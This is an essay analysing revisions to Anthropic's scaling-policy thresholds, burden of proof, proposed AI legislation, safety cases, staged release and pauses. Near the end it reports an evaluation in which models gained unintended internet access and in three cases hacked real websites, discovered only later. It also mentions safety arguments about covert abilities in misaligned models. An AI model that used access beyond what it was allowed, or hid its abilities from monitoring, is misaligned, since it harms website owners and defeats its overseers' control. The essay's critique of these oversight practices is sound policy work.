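Under the revised CB-2 threshold, a model has to give its users more help than before to qualify, but the weapon need not be as destructive. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of policy changes, records that Anthropic called the change a clarification rather than a substantive revision.

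That description is hard to accept, because the new wording may have changed the result. As The Next Web notes, the August report found that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The February standard was "significantly help", though the models might still have fallen short of it because it also required help with weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic could have settled this by judging the same models under both wordings.

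The change probably made little difference to Fable 5's users, because Anthropic's plan for CB-2 is to extend its filters to more biological work, and it had already done that in June. The determination matters more for what Anthropic tells other companies and governments, since it recommends much stronger security across the whole industry once a model reaches CB-2.

Anthropic first changed the AI research threshold in April, because "compress two years of progress" could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. It clarified that it meant the former. The July change excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, but would now rise by only 7 without AI because other sources of progress are weakening. If AI keeps it at 14, AI has doubled the pace compared with what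 would otherwise have happened, but the index is rising no faster than before. This does not meet the July threshold, because the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

The August report also came close to setting a numerical threshold for when a model could replace researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes CoBench, a test of how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff. An unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. These scores understate how much of the work models can do, because the test leaves out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. However, CoBench only tests the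 diagnosis of past problems, which is one part of research.

### Do the thresholds move when models get close?

Critics suspect that companies redefine a threshold when a model is about to cross it, and the dates of Anthropic's changes fit that suspicion. Anthropic reworded CB-2 two days before it released Claude Opus 4.8 and two weeks before Mythos 5. The August report assessed models as of July 15, and Anthropic reworded the AI research threshold a week before that date.

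Anthropic had made similar changes before. Its 2023 policy set a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate on their own. In October 2024 it turned that threshold into a checkpoint that led only to more testing and preparation, because it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. On May 14, in the same month that it released Opus 4, it added more kinds of company insider to the list of attackers its security did not have to stop. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of retreating just as Opus 4 made the commitments matter.

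Mowshowitz expects any leading lab to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects labs to treat a threshold as crossed when a model is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to capture. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions, but he wants companies to keep their commitments even when a particular result "should not count", because people rushing to release a model will find reasons why the rule doesn't apply. Advance commitments are largely meant to prevent this. He would allow a rule to become more lenient, but only on strong evidence, and less readily when a release is pending.

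The defence is that the early definitions were poor, and nobody could fully discover this until models came close to meeting them. A company that kept a badly worded threshold would restrict harmless models or release dangerous ones. Anthropic also publishes every change, with the old and new text and a reason, and some changes made its policy stricter, such as giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews in April 2026. The best evidence for the defence came on November 10, when Anthropic determined that the company as a whole had met the reworded AI research threshold, based on its overall pace of progress and what it expected from future models. It had written a day earlier that Mythos 5.2 itself had not met the threshold. The July change, whatever its purpose, therefore did not make the threshold impossible to meet.

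Both sides can be right, because a definition can be faulty and the company can have a motive to correct the faults that get in its way. In the August report, Anthropic is most concerned about a self-reinforcing process in which computing power and better algorithms together produce a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. The doubling in its threshold is an early warning of that process, so the exact point matters little and some rewording is harmless. But an early warning is useful only if the company acts on it promptly, and repeated debate about what counts as a doubling uses up the time the warning was meant to provide.

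### Who has to prove what

In a close case, the decision may depend less on the evidence than on who has to prove their claim. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss 50 times the cost of restricting it. If the developer has to show that the probability is below 2%, it must restrict the model. If a regulator has to show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, the developer can release it. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for every model with a probability between 2% and 50%. At the upper end of that range, the expected loss from releasing the model is 25 times the cost of restricting it.

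Under the policy in force when Anthropic released Opus 4, a model needed stronger safeguards unless the company could show that it did not. Since February 2026, the AI research threshold has counted as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, which reverses the outcome whenever the company is unsure. On November 9, Anthropic called its assessment that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold "uncertain", and the next day it determined that the company had met it. Under the old rule, that uncertainty alone would have been a reason to treat the threshold as met.

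Putting the burden of proof on the developer does not help much if the developer also judges the proof. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2024 policy, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant objected that the chief executive has a huge incentive to release models. Another replied that the chief executive can only approve or reject a report, which must argue that the model is below the threshold. This limits the chief executive's discretion, but the people who write the report work for the same company. Outsiders had little opportunity to check the argument about Mythos 5.1's biological risk. *Review of the CB risk determination* found that Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version to test for other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk.

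The law could instead assign the burden based on a developer's training compute and its AI revenue or spending, so that nobody has to measure a dangerous capability to determine who must follow the rules. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

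In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would be very hard to show for biological weapons, because tests cannot confirm the danger and the developer holds most of the evidence. An attack might also take years to prepare, so even a serious risk might not be imminent. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

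One argument for making the government prove its case in court is that an official who could block any model on suspicion could favour one company over another or punish a company for political reasons. A court would require reasons and evidence. But a court could also provide this protection by reviewing whether a developer's safety argument was adequate, without requiring the government to prove that a catastrophe was close.

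In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger government powers in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

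The waiting period is the most unusual part because it would apply even without proof that a model was dangerous. A regulator would only have to decide whether a model was "much stronger" than the last one. The time-horizon results showed that comparisons between models are more reliable than estimates of absolute ability, but the regulator would still have to choose how large a difference counts.

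### Firm lines, arguments, stages or a pause

Some people would keep firm thresholds despite the uncertainty. Outsiders can easily check a fixed rule, and the company commits to it before knowing which model it will affect. If the measurements are poor, the company can set the threshold low and accept that it will restrict some harmless models. Mowshowitz's view is close to this. But a low threshold soon applies to every new model, as happened with CB-1, and the company then needs another way to decide which models need further protection.

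Another approach is to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are based on safety cases, and its risk reports resemble them. A safety case can take account of filters, security and the number of likely attackers, none of which appear in a test score. It can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. The August report's argument about misaligned models had eight main claims. The first was that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and Anthropic conceded that several of the others would fail if it were false.

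The conclusion of a safety case can be as vague as a threshold. Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have no strict definitions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In the same report, Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating to "low". Correcting the earlier rating was honest, but readers in February had received an assurance that Anthropic later thought too strong.

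A company can also release a model in stages and watch what happens. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group that defends important software, then released Fable 5 to the public with broad filters, and narrowed the filters two months later. It now requires customers' data from these models to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. A company can also reverse a release, as long as people have not downloaded the weights. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June launch and later restored it.

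Staged release works only if the company notices when something goes wrong. Mowshowitz recalls that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times. In three of those cases the models hacked real websites, and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after the incidents at OpenAI. Staging also does little about automated AI research, because the first stage is use inside the company. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but its researchers use it, and the AI research threshold is about their work.

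The last position is that companies should stop or slow down while they cannot measure the danger. Anthropic has some sympathy with this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes the company's statement that effectively slowing development "would likely be a good thing", but argues that Anthropic understated both the risks and how hard the technology will be to control. The main objection to one company pausing alone is that less careful competitors would continue. This objection is much weaker against a pause that governments enforce on everyone, although governments would have to detect violations in other countries.

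Amodei opposes a general pause. But in the November essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. No incident had prompted the training delay. A company can evidently slow down without a test result that requires it to. To resume general release, though, Anthropic will have to decide when the filters are good enough, which requires estimating how often an attacker can get past them and how much harm the model could then do.
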